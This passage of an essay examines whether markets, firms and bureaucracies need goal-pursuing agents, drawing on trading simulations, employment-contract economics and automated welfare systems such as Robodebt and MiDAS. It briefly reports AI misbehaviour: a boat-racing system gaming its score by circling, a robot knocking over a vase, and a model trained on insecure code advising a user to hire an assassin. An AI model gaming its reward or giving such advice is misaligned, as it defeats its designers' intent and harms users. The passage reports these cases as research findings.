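Sunder describes a trade-off that limits the loss of efficiency even in unfavourable markets. Suppose a seller has one unit that costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at 1, and a huge crowd of other buyers value it at a smaller amount, β. If everyone bids at random up to their value, the highest bid from the crowd will be almost exactly β. The best buyer's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it loses with probability β, and the market then wastes 1 − β. A higher β makes this waste more likely but smaller, and the average waste, β(1 − β), is never more than a quarter. Average efficiency therefore cannot fall below 75 per cent, and letting sellers name prices too raises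 the minimum to 81 per cent.

The programs also benefited from a seemingly minor rule that cancelled all other offers after each trade, so traders who had not yet found a partner could try again. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, simulated markets of 200 random traders with and without this rule. Average efficiency was 91 per cent with it and 50 per cent when each trader had only one chance to name a price. A person whose bid fails can decide to make another, but the random programs depended on the auction for further attempts, so the rule supplied persistence that would otherwise have had to come from the traders.

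### Whether avoiding a loss is already a goal

Gode and Sunder called the no-loss rule a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that it is part of the traders' behaviour. A market can reasonably stop people from bidding more money than they have. But to stop them from bidding more than a good is worth to them, the organisers would have to interrogate every buyer about their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate it, which no free market does. Gjerstad and Shachat therefore see the rule as a form of individual rationality, which means taking part only in trades that leave you at least as well off as before. If they are right, the rise from 78.3 to 98.7 per cent shows how much the market gains when its traders are rational in this limited sense.

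Sunder's later account mostly accepts the point. It assumes that traders are free to refuse offers and have the judgement to avoid losses, and concludes that a "weak pursuit of self-interest may be sufficient" for an efficient market. Sunder adds that the no-loss condition is so weak that it barely differs from a budget constraint. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise finds that the programs are more rational than people had thought, because they make only trades that improve their position, although they never look for the best one.

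Gjerstad and Shachat are right about where the rule belongs, but the constrained programs are still not optimizers. Each one checks a price against a limit, such as "never pay more than 10," and doesn't look for a better price or change its approach when a bid fails. Traders needed a standard for refusing bad trades for the market to work, but they didn't have to pursue a goal.

### Prices need a little learning

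The random programs did much worse than people at finding the right price. Gjerstad and Shachat measured how widely prices varied within a trading period, and the standard deviation was typically 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for people. They compare the programs' market to a grain exchange where wheat sells for $624 just after opening, $371 ten minutes later and $736 after that, with similar swings every day.

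Prices did get closer to equilibrium within each period, but Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, attribute this to the order of trades rather than to the programs. The traders with the most to gain tend to trade first. In the small market above, once the buyer at 10 and the seller at 3 have left, the only profitable trade remaining is between the buyer at 8 and the seller at 6, so the price must fall between 6 and 8. Brewer and colleagues removed this effect by passing each value or cost to another trader as soon as someone had used it. Prices then still converged when people traded, but not when the random programs did.

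In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that even the average price can be wrong when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to 50. But a random seller never asks less than 50 and usually asks more, so the average price stays above 50.

Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a program that aims for a certain profit margin and adjusts it after seeing recent bids, asks and trades. Its prices came much closer to those of human traders. Gjerstad and Shachat report similar success with a program that estimates how likely others are to accept each offer and picks the one with the highest expected profit. Its prices had a standard deviation of 1.74, almost the same as people's.

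This gives some support to the necessity explanation, because these programs pursue a goal and use feedback, if only in a small way. However, their only goal is the one their designers assigned. Harder markets may require more of traders. Duffy describes an experiment by Van Boening and Wilcox in which sellers had to pay a large cost to take part, without knowing how many others would. People were much less efficient than in an ordinary double auction, and the random programs did significantly worse than people.

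### Why traders chase profit anyway

Real markets have many ambitious traders, even if a market can manage without them, because traders care about their own share of the gains, which depends heavily on strategy. In *Speed traps* (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2023), 746 students traded in markets that included versions of Cliff and Bruten's program. When a fast version was the only seller, it could have charged high prices, but it lowered its price too quickly and the buyers took most of the gains. A slower version often did about as well as a person.

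More capable traders may also divide the gains from trade less equally. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated an auction in which language models bid for households that sell electricity to each other. The models produced more trade in the early rounds than random bidders did. But when models bid for every household, the sellers pushed prices above the level that game theory predicts and took a growing share of the gains.

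A bank therefore has good reason to hire someone who seeks profit, even if the market as a whole would do equally well without profit-seeking. This is a third explanation of why institutions contain optimizers, besides availability and necessity, and it weakens the argument from institutions.

People also bring habits that markets would be better off without. In laboratory markets for an asset that pays dividends, inexperienced people often bid the price far above what the dividends justify, and then it crashes. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models trading in such markets usually kept the price near that level. This fits the premise that institutions can't get people's useful abilities without their other traits, but because the models are agents too, it isn't evidence about whether markets can do without agents.

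### Knowledge that only one person has

In all these auctions, the experimenters gave the traders their values and costs. Duffy suggests that assuming traders know these amounts may be more restrictive than the no-loss rule, since real firms sometimes misjudge them and go bankrupt.

A market is useful because nobody knows every buyer's value and every seller's cost. That missing information is much of what makes the problem hard. Anyone who knew all six numbers in the small market could sort the buyers from highest value to lowest and the sellers from lowest cost to highest, then match them by rote until the next buyer's value was below the next seller's cost.

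The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He accepted that economists had already worked out the mathematics of the best allocation, but argued that no single mind could ever have the necessary data. Much of it is what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as where there is surplus stock or which vehicle is about to make a journey half empty. Statistics sent to a central board lose these details because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the people who are familiar with the circumstances.

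Hayek leaves the decision with the person on the spot because of what that person knows, and his argument would apply equally to a device with the same knowledge. If a machine could record the knowledge and send it elsewhere, his reason for leaving the decision with that person would disappear.

### Moving control to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model this possibility in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. For example, a business might have a headquarters and two managers, each running a café. All three can put effort into the business, such as by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. Whoever owns the shops and ovens has more reason to make the effort, because owners have a better bargaining position when the three divide the profits.

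Two numbers determine the result. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés. The second, α, is the fraction of the value of their effort that managers could still get if they worked alone. Under the model's rule for dividing profits, central ownership raises one part of a manager's incentive from 1/6 to λ/6, while local ownership adds α/2. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive if

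λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or equivalently λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much incentive when it owns everything, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If managers could get 20 per cent of the value on their own, coordination would have to make their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Hayek's argument corresponds to the case where managers cannot pass on their knowledge. An oven is then worthless to headquarters without the manager who knows what to bake in it. If headquarters owned both shops, its own incentives would not improve and the managers' would weaken, so local ownership is better. Once AI can record what the managers know, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the oven, and the earlier condition applies again.

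Headquarters also needs to be able to use all this information. If it can keep track of only K out of N cafés, the condition (assuming that the managers are alike) becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow only ten needs λ above 12. If AI lets it follow all 100, a λ of about 1.2 is enough.

In the model, managers learn about their neighbourhood because they will profit from doing so, and local ownership is partly a way of motivating them. A program that studied local tastes because someone had assigned it the task would not need a share of the café. Part of the case for local control therefore comes from the need to motivate human managers, which also arises whenever a firm delegates to an employee.

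Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to businesses that centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a store manager's job was to "execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked.

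In both companies, local managers lost much of their planning role but still carried out the plans. The availability explanation predicts this if the companies valued the managers mainly for their knowledge. But people at headquarters still chose the goals and could change the system when it performed badly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is about the best place for control. Moving control from a store to a head office does not show that an institution can do without anyone who pursues goals.

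Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local decisions to remain useful when cases are rare, or during turbulence and innovation. They also think that AI systems spread across an organisation may need their own authority to act when something unforeseen happens. That would replace local people with local AI agents, as the necessity explanation predicts.

### Allocating goods and discovering them

The auctions allocate existing goods among people who already know what they want. Participants in markets also discover new goods, new uses for old ones and cheaper ways to make them. For example, someone had to find out how to supply the good for 3 when others needed 6 or 9.

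The evidence from allocation favours the availability explanation, but it is moderate at best. People sought profit in markets long before anyone could try random traders, and in the simple double auction, seeking profit added almost nothing to the total gains. A defender of the necessity explanation can reply that the success of random traders is no surprise, because allocation is not an open-ended problem. Anyone with the full list of values and costs could write down the steps for solving it.

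The need to discover new products supports the necessity explanation. A program that picks a number from 1 to 200 cannot offer a product that nobody has thought of, just as Langlois's peg-sorting machine cannot handle a whale. Random choice is also less suited to finding products than to setting prices, since a random price between 1 and 200 is often good enough to produce a trade, but a random recipe is rarely worth eating. Discovery could still work by chance if many businesses tried things at random and the failures went bankrupt, but each failure would cost somebody money.

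A better reply is that a non-agentic problem-solver could supply the good ideas that discovery needs. It could suggest a hundred new biscuits for a bakery to test. But somebody would still have to notice that the best one sells only in winter, find out why, and decide whether to change the recipe or when the biscuit is sold. This work fits the necessity explanation's premises about feedback and revision. It might be possible to divide it among components with no goals of their own, but the auction experiments did not test this, because the experimenters had done the discovering before trading began.

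## The employment contract and the purchase of judgement

Firms pay people a wage to turn up and deal with whatever work comes up, even though they could buy much of that work as finished jobs at agreed prices. A bakery, for example, could buy new biscuit recipes from freelancers and pay somebody else to find out why the best one sells only in winter, but more often it hires a baker. Economists have spent decades asking why. Their answers show which human abilities firms pay for, and whether they also pay for people's goals.

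### Paying for the right to decide later

*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compares two kinds of contract. A sales contract fixes the task and the price in advance, while an employment contract fixes a wage and a range of tasks from which the employer later chooses. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) describes authority in this sense as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set.

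In Simon's example, an employer hiring a secretary doesn't yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary has no great preference among them. Postponing the choice therefore hardly inconveniences the secretary and helps the employer a lot. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon compared this to the advantage of keeping resources liquid when the future is uncertain.

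To illustrate the model, suppose a firm will need one of two tasks tomorrow, each equally likely. The right task is worth 10 to the firm and the wrong one 4. The worker's time and trouble amount to 2 for the first task and 3 for the second. If the firm and the worker settle on the first task today, it will be worth 7 on average, which leaves 5 after subtracting the worker's time and trouble. Settling on the second leaves 4. If the firm can wait until tomorrow to choose, the work is always worth 10 and the worker's time and trouble average 2.5, which leaves 7.5.

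If the second task is instead dangerous and costs the worker 12, the wage has to cover an average cost of 7, and employment leaves the firm only 3. The firm would make 5 by fixing the first task in advance. An employer who has already agreed a wage will order the dangerous task whenever it is the useful one, even though it costs the worker more than it is worth. Once the second task costs more than 8, employment is less profitable than fixing the first task, and a sensible contract leaves the second task out of the allowed set.

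All the extra value in this example comes from the employer, who finds out which task the firm needs. The worker has to be able to do both tasks and be willing to take orders. Simon's model therefore explains why a firm would pay for obedience, but not why it would pay for initiative. It also gives the firm a reason to prefer a secretary who doesn't mind which letter comes next, because the firm can then pay less for the freedom to choose. The ideal secretary would have no preferences at all, but no firm could hire such a worker in 1951.

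### What obedience costs

The employer may not need authority even for this. *Complexity and Contract* (MacLeod, 2000) shows that a sales contract works just as well if the two sides can renegotiate before the work begins. If they agree on the first task at a price of 2 but the employer turns out to need the second, the employer can offer 3 for the second task instead. The worker is no worse off, and the employer makes 7 rather than 2. Over both possibilities the employer averages 7.5, the same as under employment.

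Bargaining goes this smoothly only when each side knows what the other will accept. In *Employee or Contractor?*, Raith (2023) assumes that they don't, and explains employment differently. A contractor can adapt as well as an employee can, since either will fix the database rather than the website if the customer needs that. But the contractor can decline the job or ask for more money, while the employee has promised to be available.

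That promise is valuable even when there is only one task. Suppose the task is always worth 10 to the firm, and costs the worker 2 on easy days and 6 on hard days. Easy and hard days are equally common, and only the worker can tell them apart. A firm that offers a contractor 6 every day always gets the work done and makes 4. A firm that offers 2 makes 8, but only on easy days, so it also averages 4. An employer who could pay a steady wage of 4, the worker's average cost, would make 6.

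But the worker loses 2 by turning up on a hard day, and the employer can punish absence only by dismissal, so the job has to be worth keeping. Suppose the firm pays only for days worked, a dismissed worker has nothing better to go to, and the worker values each day at 90 per cent of the day before. A wage of 4.2 is then just enough to make the worker turn up on a hard day. The worker loses 1.8 that day, which equals the value to the worker of earning 0.2 above average cost on every later day. A less patient worker, who values each day at half the day before, would need 5.

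Raith calls the extra pay an obedience wage premium. Employers pay it because workers have goals besides the job, such as avoiding work on hard days. Employers would not need to pay this premium for a program. The program's running costs might vary, and its owner might have a reason to hide them, but the program itself would not.

Other parts of Raith's explanation have little to do with goals. A small firm may not have enough work for both a database specialist and a website specialist, but may have enough for one person who can do both jobs. Employees have varied jobs partly because firms pay a regular wage only to people who always have something to do. Employment loses its advantage when many people can do the same job at short notice, as Uber drivers can, because a firm can then offer a low price and expect somebody to accept it.

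### When the worker knows more than the employer

In Simon's model, the employer knows which task the firm needs done. In many jobs the worker knows better, like Hayek's person on the spot, so the employer has to decide whether to let the worker choose the task. Two well-known treatments of this problem are by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) and by Wouter Dessein (2002).

Suppose a firm has to decide what fraction of a warehouse to fill. The right fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The branch manager knows the right fraction but likes a busy branch, and so always wants to fill a little more. Economists call this extra amount the manager's bias. The firm's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

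If the manager decides, the error always equals the bias, b, and the loss is b². If head office decides without the manager's knowledge, its best choice is to fill half the warehouse. The average loss is then the variance of the right fraction, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegation is better if

b² < 1/12, or equivalently b < 0.29.

If a manager overfills by a tenth of the warehouse, the firm loses 0.01, about an eighth of what it would lose through ignorance. Forbidding the manager to fill more than nine tenths reduces the loss to about 0.0087. With the best such limit, delegation remains worthwhile until the bias reaches 0.5. Benefit offices face a similar choice when they decide how much discretion to give caseworkers.

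Head office could also ask the manager for the right figure and then make the decision itself. But if it believed the answer, the manager would add 0.1. If head office started subtracting 0.1, the manager would add more, and soon head office could learn nothing from an exact figure. In the standard model of such advice, only vague answers are believable, and a manager with a bias of 0.1 can credibly report only whether the right fraction is above or below 0.3. Head office then fills 0.65 or 0.15 of the warehouse, and its average loss is about 0.031, three times the loss from letting the manager decide.

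| Manager's bias | Loss if the manager decides | Loss if head office asks, then decides | Loss if head office decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Dessein's general result is that an employer should delegate rather than ask for advice, unless the bias is too large relative to the employer's uncertainty.

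The top row of the table matters most for the availability explanation because it shows that asking an unbiased adviser works as well as delegating. In this model, a firm lets people act on their knowledge because their own goals make their reports unreliable. So when an institution grants discretion, we can't conclude that the work required somebody who acts. A non-agentic problem-solver with the manager's knowledge could have answered the question.

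The model leaves out much of what managers do. In the model, the manager chooses one number, once, and never has to notice problems such as a roof leaking onto the stock. A program's answers can also be biased if whoever built it chose the wrong data or the wrong target, and head office might not find out for years.

People also need a reason to acquire knowledge. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) summarises their result that workers have less reason to investigate a problem if a well-informed boss may overrule them. The boss may therefore do better by staying uninformed, which amounts to a believable promise not to interfere. A firm that does this gives up some control to motivate a person, much as Brynjolfsson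 and Hitzig's café owners do when they let managers own their shops.

### Why nobody can write the whole contract

In theory an employer could avoid both giving orders and leaving decisions to the employee by writing a contract that lists every situation that might arise and what to do in each. Economists call this a complete contract. MacLeod calculates what one would cost for an employee with several tasks. Suppose that each day a task may be valuable to the firm or not, and easy for the employee or not. Each task then has four possible states, so ten tasks have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. If it costs one cent to consider each combination, the contract costs about $10,000. With fifteen tasks it costs about $10 million, and with fifteen tasks and three levels of value and difficulty instead of two, it costs about $2 trillion.

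MacLeod stresses that the numbers grow too fast for any computer to handle, not just for people. But somebody who waits to see what happens has to deal with only one of the million situations. This is a good reason to have a general problem-solver available when the surprise comes, as both explanations require, but the calculation doesn't show why that problem-solver should have goals.

Employers can also pay for results, if they can measure them. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric tried paying secretaries by the keystroke, and one of them spent lunch breaks hitting the same key over and over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to find repairs that customers don't need. Following the economists Holmström and Milgrom, they point out that a firm may do better to pay a flat salary, because rewarding the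 measurable part of a job would lead employees to neglect the rest.

MacLeod's alternative is for the employer to judge the work afterwards and pay a bonus if it was good. A restaurant owner can do this by tasting the chef's food. MacLeod thought such contracts worked because people are better than machines at recognising patterns, and observed that no known device could replace the owner's palate. This was a claim about the technology of 2000, so it explains the use of human judgement in these contracts by the lack of an alternative. The owner's contribution is to answer the question of whether a dish is good.

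In some jobs, there is no time to wait for orders or renegotiate. A fire crew in a burning building can't stop to agree a new price with the city. A surgeon who finds something unexpected during an operation has to deal with it immediately, and a teacher has to respond to a strange question while the class waits. MacLeod notes that many less dramatic jobs are similar, because employers expect their staff to absorb the firm's objectives and make decisions on its behalf.

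These workers take a risk that MacLeod calls ex post hold-up. A firefighter may do something dangerous and necessary, and the city may then decide that the existing salary was reward enough. If firefighters expect this, they may hold back. The city therefore needs to convince them that it will reward them later, for example through a long relationship that both sides want to continue. This problem would disappear if firefighters had no interests of their own, but the city would still need somebody to enter the building, see that the stairs were gone and find another way up.

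### How law and custom fill the gaps

Incomplete contracts work surprisingly well between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human mover who is also paid by the box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, walks around it.

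Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the written contract is only part of the agreement, because law and custom add implied terms. A mover who breaks a vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Because both sides know this, they can safely sign a contract that doesn't cover everything. The employer expects the mover to avoid obvious damage, and the mover expects to be excused from finishing the job if the employer locks the door.

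A rule against knocking things over would not be enough. Perhaps nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, but if the vase is sacred to those patients, they may care about it more than anything in the boxes. The mover has to predict what the community would condemn, and in hard cases may have to ask a lawyer.

The mover therefore predicts whether people would object to breaking the vase and acts on that prediction, two things that a machine might do separately. The prediction takes judgement, which a non-agentic problem-solver could supply. Acting on it requires that the objection matter to whoever is acting. It matters to people because they want money, friends and a clear conscience. Here a worker's own goals are useful to the employer, because without them fines and disapproval would have no effect.

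But an assigned goal might serve the same purpose as the fear of dismissal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that predict what a community would judge wrongful and count it as a loss. Such a system would need accurate predictions and a goal that gave them enough weight, and neither is easy to provide.

The robot's behaviour also shows that removing people's own goals does not remove the problem of incomplete instructions. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to win races. The system scored highly by going round in circles and hitting the same targets, and never finished. Like the secretary with the repeated keystroke, it exploited a gap in its instructions, although it had no use for extra pay.

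### Hiring an AI agent

Hadfield and Koh (2025) apply these ideas to AI agents in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They observe that most people dislike work to some extent, and that firms do much of their monitoring for this reason. If developers can design AI agents that don't shirk, firms could save the cost of supervision and perhaps grow much larger, since the difficulty of coordinating and motivating people partly limits their size.

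Hadfield and Koh are much less confident that firms will know what these agents are pursuing. Developers train an agent towards a goal, but can't be sure it has learned that goal rather than another that led to similar behaviour in training. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a language model to write code with security flaws, and it then also gave bad advice on unrelated subjects, including suggesting that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. In the warehouse example, an employer usually has some idea of a human manager's bias, because managers tend to want familiar things such as pay, status and an easier life. An AI agent's bias could be smaller on average but still harder to guess.

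In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh's chapter, Bryan (2025) assumes for the sake of argument that we can tell an agent what we want and that it will try to do it. The agent would still need information that employees may prefer to hide, and customers, suppliers and regulators would still have to be willing to deal with it. AI agents might also negotiate a 20,000-page contract covering more contingencies than any human could understand. Bryan asks who would sign it, and whether that person should be liable for terms nobody could read.

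Even that contract would have gaps. At fifty contingencies a page, it would cover a million, roughly enough for MacLeod's employee with ten simple tasks. The parties would depend on good faith for everything else, and Bryan wonders what would make an AI agent act in good faith. Money and the hope of future business are much of the reason people do. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers typically train agents for narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, so a promise of later payment may give an agent no reason to cooperate now.

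Courts would have a similar problem. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring a registered person or company to answer for each agent, but the law seldom holds people responsible for behaviour they could neither foresee nor control. The law could also let agents own property and be sued, as corporations can. A court could then compensate the victim from the agent's assets, but the prospect of losing those assets would deter the agent only if they helped it achieve its goals.

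The availability explanation accounts for this dependence on self-interest better than the idea that institutions need components with goals of their own. Courts, wages and reputations influence people through their goals because people were who these arrangements had to control. Bryan similarly argues that the fixed features of organisations usually exist because they suited the technology and society of their time. He expects these features to change slowly, so AI agents may be useful in principle for many years before firms can make full use of them.

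### Which needs survive

In these models, firms make most of their concessions because workers have goals of their own. They pay a premium so that people will turn up on hard days, accept overfilled warehouses in exchange for local knowledge, and avoid rewarding what they can measure because employees would exploit it. A firm that could get the same work from a component with no goals of its own would need none of these concessions, which favours the availability explanation.

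Economic models of employment are weaker evidence than they seem that institutions rely on human decision-makers only for lack of an alternative, since economists assumed much of that result. If a model defines a manager's bias as an error, the bias can only do harm in that model. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, complained that theories built on self-interest and opportunism leave out important parts of how organisations work, including authority, coordination and identification. An employee who identifies with an organisation takes on its goals, and may take care not to break a vase at work without thinking about the penalty for breaking it.

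Identification also blurs the line between the goals people are assigned and their own. In the 1930s Simon studied the playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the purpose of the recreation programme but argued constantly about money. One saw a playground as a green space that needed maintenance, and the other saw it as a place for children to play under adult guidance. Simon later helped test this tendency by giving executives the same description of a company's troubles. Sales executives mostly saw a sales problem, and manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation.

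If a job can produce this kind of partiality, some of the branch manager's bias may come from being told to look after the branch. An AI agent given the same assignment might overfill the warehouse too. Replacing people with AI agents would then save the obedience premium but leave some of the bias. Replacing people with systems that only answer questions might remove more of it, provided nobody had trained those systems to favour the branch.

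The best reply in defence of the necessity explanation is that employers hire people precisely to pursue an assigned goal through unforeseen events. The fire crew illustrates this better than the secretary who takes dictation, because the secretary's employer makes every choice. An adviser on the radio could tell the crew how fires spread through old buildings, but conditions change faster than anyone can describe them, and the people inside have to keep trying to rescue the occupants after the plan fails. Even Drexler accepts a single agent for decisions this fast.

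It is less clear how far the reply extends to slower work. A department store buyer also has to keep pursuing a goal when a supplier goes bankrupt, but has days to consult somebody. The store could divide the work as Drexler suggests, among a planner, a clerk who places orders and a stock report. The models of employment don't show whether this would work as well as a single buyer, because they assume the worker can pursue a goal and cover only how to pay for that ability.

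A task might need a component that has general problem-solving ability, uses feedback to pursue an assigned goal, or has goals of its own. Every job where surprises are common still needs general problem-solving. Work where events leave no time to consult anyone still needs a component that uses feedback to pursue an assigned goal, and slower work may need one too. In the models, firms have no comparable reason to want workers with goals of their own. Wages and penalties are effective because workers have such goals, but that is also largely why firms need them.

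## Benefit offices that replaced caseworkers with rules

Caseworkers in benefit offices know more about their cases than head office does, and they may be biased for or against a claimant. Governments spent much of the twentieth century trying to control that bias with written rules, appeals and supervisors' signatures. Then they found that software could make most decisions without a caseworker.

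The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of the impersonal official in *Economy and Society* (1922). Weber's ideal official applies general rules to everyone alike, without affection or anger, and keeps private interests out of the office. During working hours, this official pursues only an assigned goal.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that welfare workers, police officers and other front-line staff have so much discretion that their routines and shortcuts in effect become public policy, whatever the legislature wrote. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis give examples of the choices such staff make, such as whether an applicant is employable or whether a student's parents count as unwilling to pay towards the student's upkeep.

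Lipsky's finding fits both explanations. Offices may need discretion because unforeseen cases keep arising, or they may have tolerated it because only people could supply judgement, and people's own opinions came with it.

### Dutch students and speeding drivers

Bovens and Zouridis followed two Dutch agencies as computers took over their decisions. The officials who gave grants to gifted students from poor families had once treated a grant as a favour rather than a right. Most of them knew their students, and they sometimes rang to ask how the students were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

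In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. The Student Finance Act of 1986 laid down the whole assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person looked at the case only if the student formally objected.

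Traffic fines changed much faster. Until 1990, a speeding driver in the Netherlands dealt with several people who could be lenient. The police officer could give a warning, the prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. That year the country moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine. Prosecutors had sometimes reduced a fine when a driver could show that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

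Before either agency gave its work to a computer, legislators rewrote that open-ended work as a list of conditions and consequences. Bovens and Zouridis contrast laws of this kind with laws that only name the interests an official must weigh, which are much harder to program. By the time software decided Dutch grants, the task was close to rote, so automating it does not favour either explanation over the other.

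By the mid-1990s, students were complaining so much that the grants agency reorganised itself, partly because it had lost sight of the people it served. However, the computer did not reduce girls' grants because they could sew. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that decisions followed the law much more closely when software covered the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it covered only part and officials relied on it too heavily.

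Some discretion moved to the software's designers, who had to choose how to define vague terms. A court rejected the way they had programmed the rules on students' travel expenses. When a designer misreads a rule, the mistake affects every student in the country instead of one caseworker's caseload.

### Robodebt

Australia's Social Security Act 1991 bases income support on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. Between 2015 and 2019, the government looked for overpayments through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme instead took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often as a single annual figure, and divided it evenly among the fortnights.

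Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. They truthfully report no earnings for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so they appear to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they claimed benefits.

Suppose, using simplified rates, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. The claimant correctly received A$600 a fortnight and owes nothing. But the computer assumes earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced the benefit to A$200, so it finds an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total. Robodebt also charged a 10 per cent penalty, which brings the demand to A$5,720.

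Averaging income gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) reprints the commission's overview. Before Robodebt, compliance officers had used the same tax data only to pick out about 20,000 suspicious files a year. An officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the figures still didn't match, required the employer to detail what it had paid. Officers used averages only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average reflected their real income.

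Robodebt made recipients disprove the figure instead, for jobs they had held up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards a website. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and the department used the average for those who didn't.

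From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

The government's lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. When members of the appeals tribunal set debts aside because an average could not prove them, the department corrected those cases but kept using averages in others. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after two recipients took it to the Federal Court.

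*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. The commission reports that the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. These figures don't give an error rate, because the government cancelled debts that were based on averaging even if the person owed something.

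The class action took longer to finish. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, group members received about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers later appealed, using evidence the commission uncovered, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the additional money, which is an average of A$3,800 each.

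### How MiDAS inferred fraud

In late 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a computer system that cost $47 million and decided whether people had lied. A state report said the system could run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

A federal judge set out the procedure in an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS compared a claimant's reports with the employer's records, and spread wages evenly over a period much as Robodebt did. One claimant's file showed earnings of exactly $733.45 in each of thirteen consecutive weeks. (The claimant later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy case, so the file illustrates the method rather than a proven mistake.)

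If the figures didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used the post. MiDAS had no means of assessing intent, but it found by default that anyone who missed the deadline had committed intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice responses led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

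The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take tax refunds and wages to collect the debt. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to Cahoo's online account in May 2014, got no reply, and a year later demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

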